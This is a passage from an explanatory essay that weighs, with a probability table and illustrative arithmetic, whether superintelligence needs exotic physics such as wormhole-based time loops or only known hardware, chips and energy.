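| Data in the loop would obey Deutsch's rule, or one as useful | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| The Earth has enough material and energy for all this | 3.1% | 0.001% |
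| Engineers could turn the resulting computer into a superintelligence | 2.8% | 0.0009% |

The known-physics claim has only three requirements: hardware, supply and the conversion of computing into intelligence. At an illustrative 90% each, they give 73%.

This kind of arithmetic can mislead, because anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each one a low probability. But the steps here differ in the evidence behind them. Chips and power stations already exist, while nobody has observed a large region of negative energy, a wormhole or a time loop.

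### If wormholes are impossible

If a future theory of quantum gravity ruled out traversable wormholes, the wormhole claim would be false. The known-physics claim would still have a 73% chance on the illustrative numbers, because none of its requirements involves wormholes. The probability of the broader claim, that superintelligence is reachable somehow, would fall by at most 2.8 percentage points, and by less if some of that 2.8% covered cases in which ordinary computers would have been enough.

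Discovering physics that allows such machines would add a possibility without removing those that experiments have already confirmed. In 1998 physicists found strong evidence that neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model did not include, but the discovery did not require computer chips to be redesigned. Similarly, Bostrom allowed that radically new physics might make it feasible to simulate the whole universe in full quantum detail, but his argument did not require this.

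New physics could still rule out possibilities that nobody has tested. For example, if gravity makes large superpositions collapse, it might limit the size of quantum computers. That would be a serious loss for some kinds of calculation, but today's AI systems run on ordinary chips.
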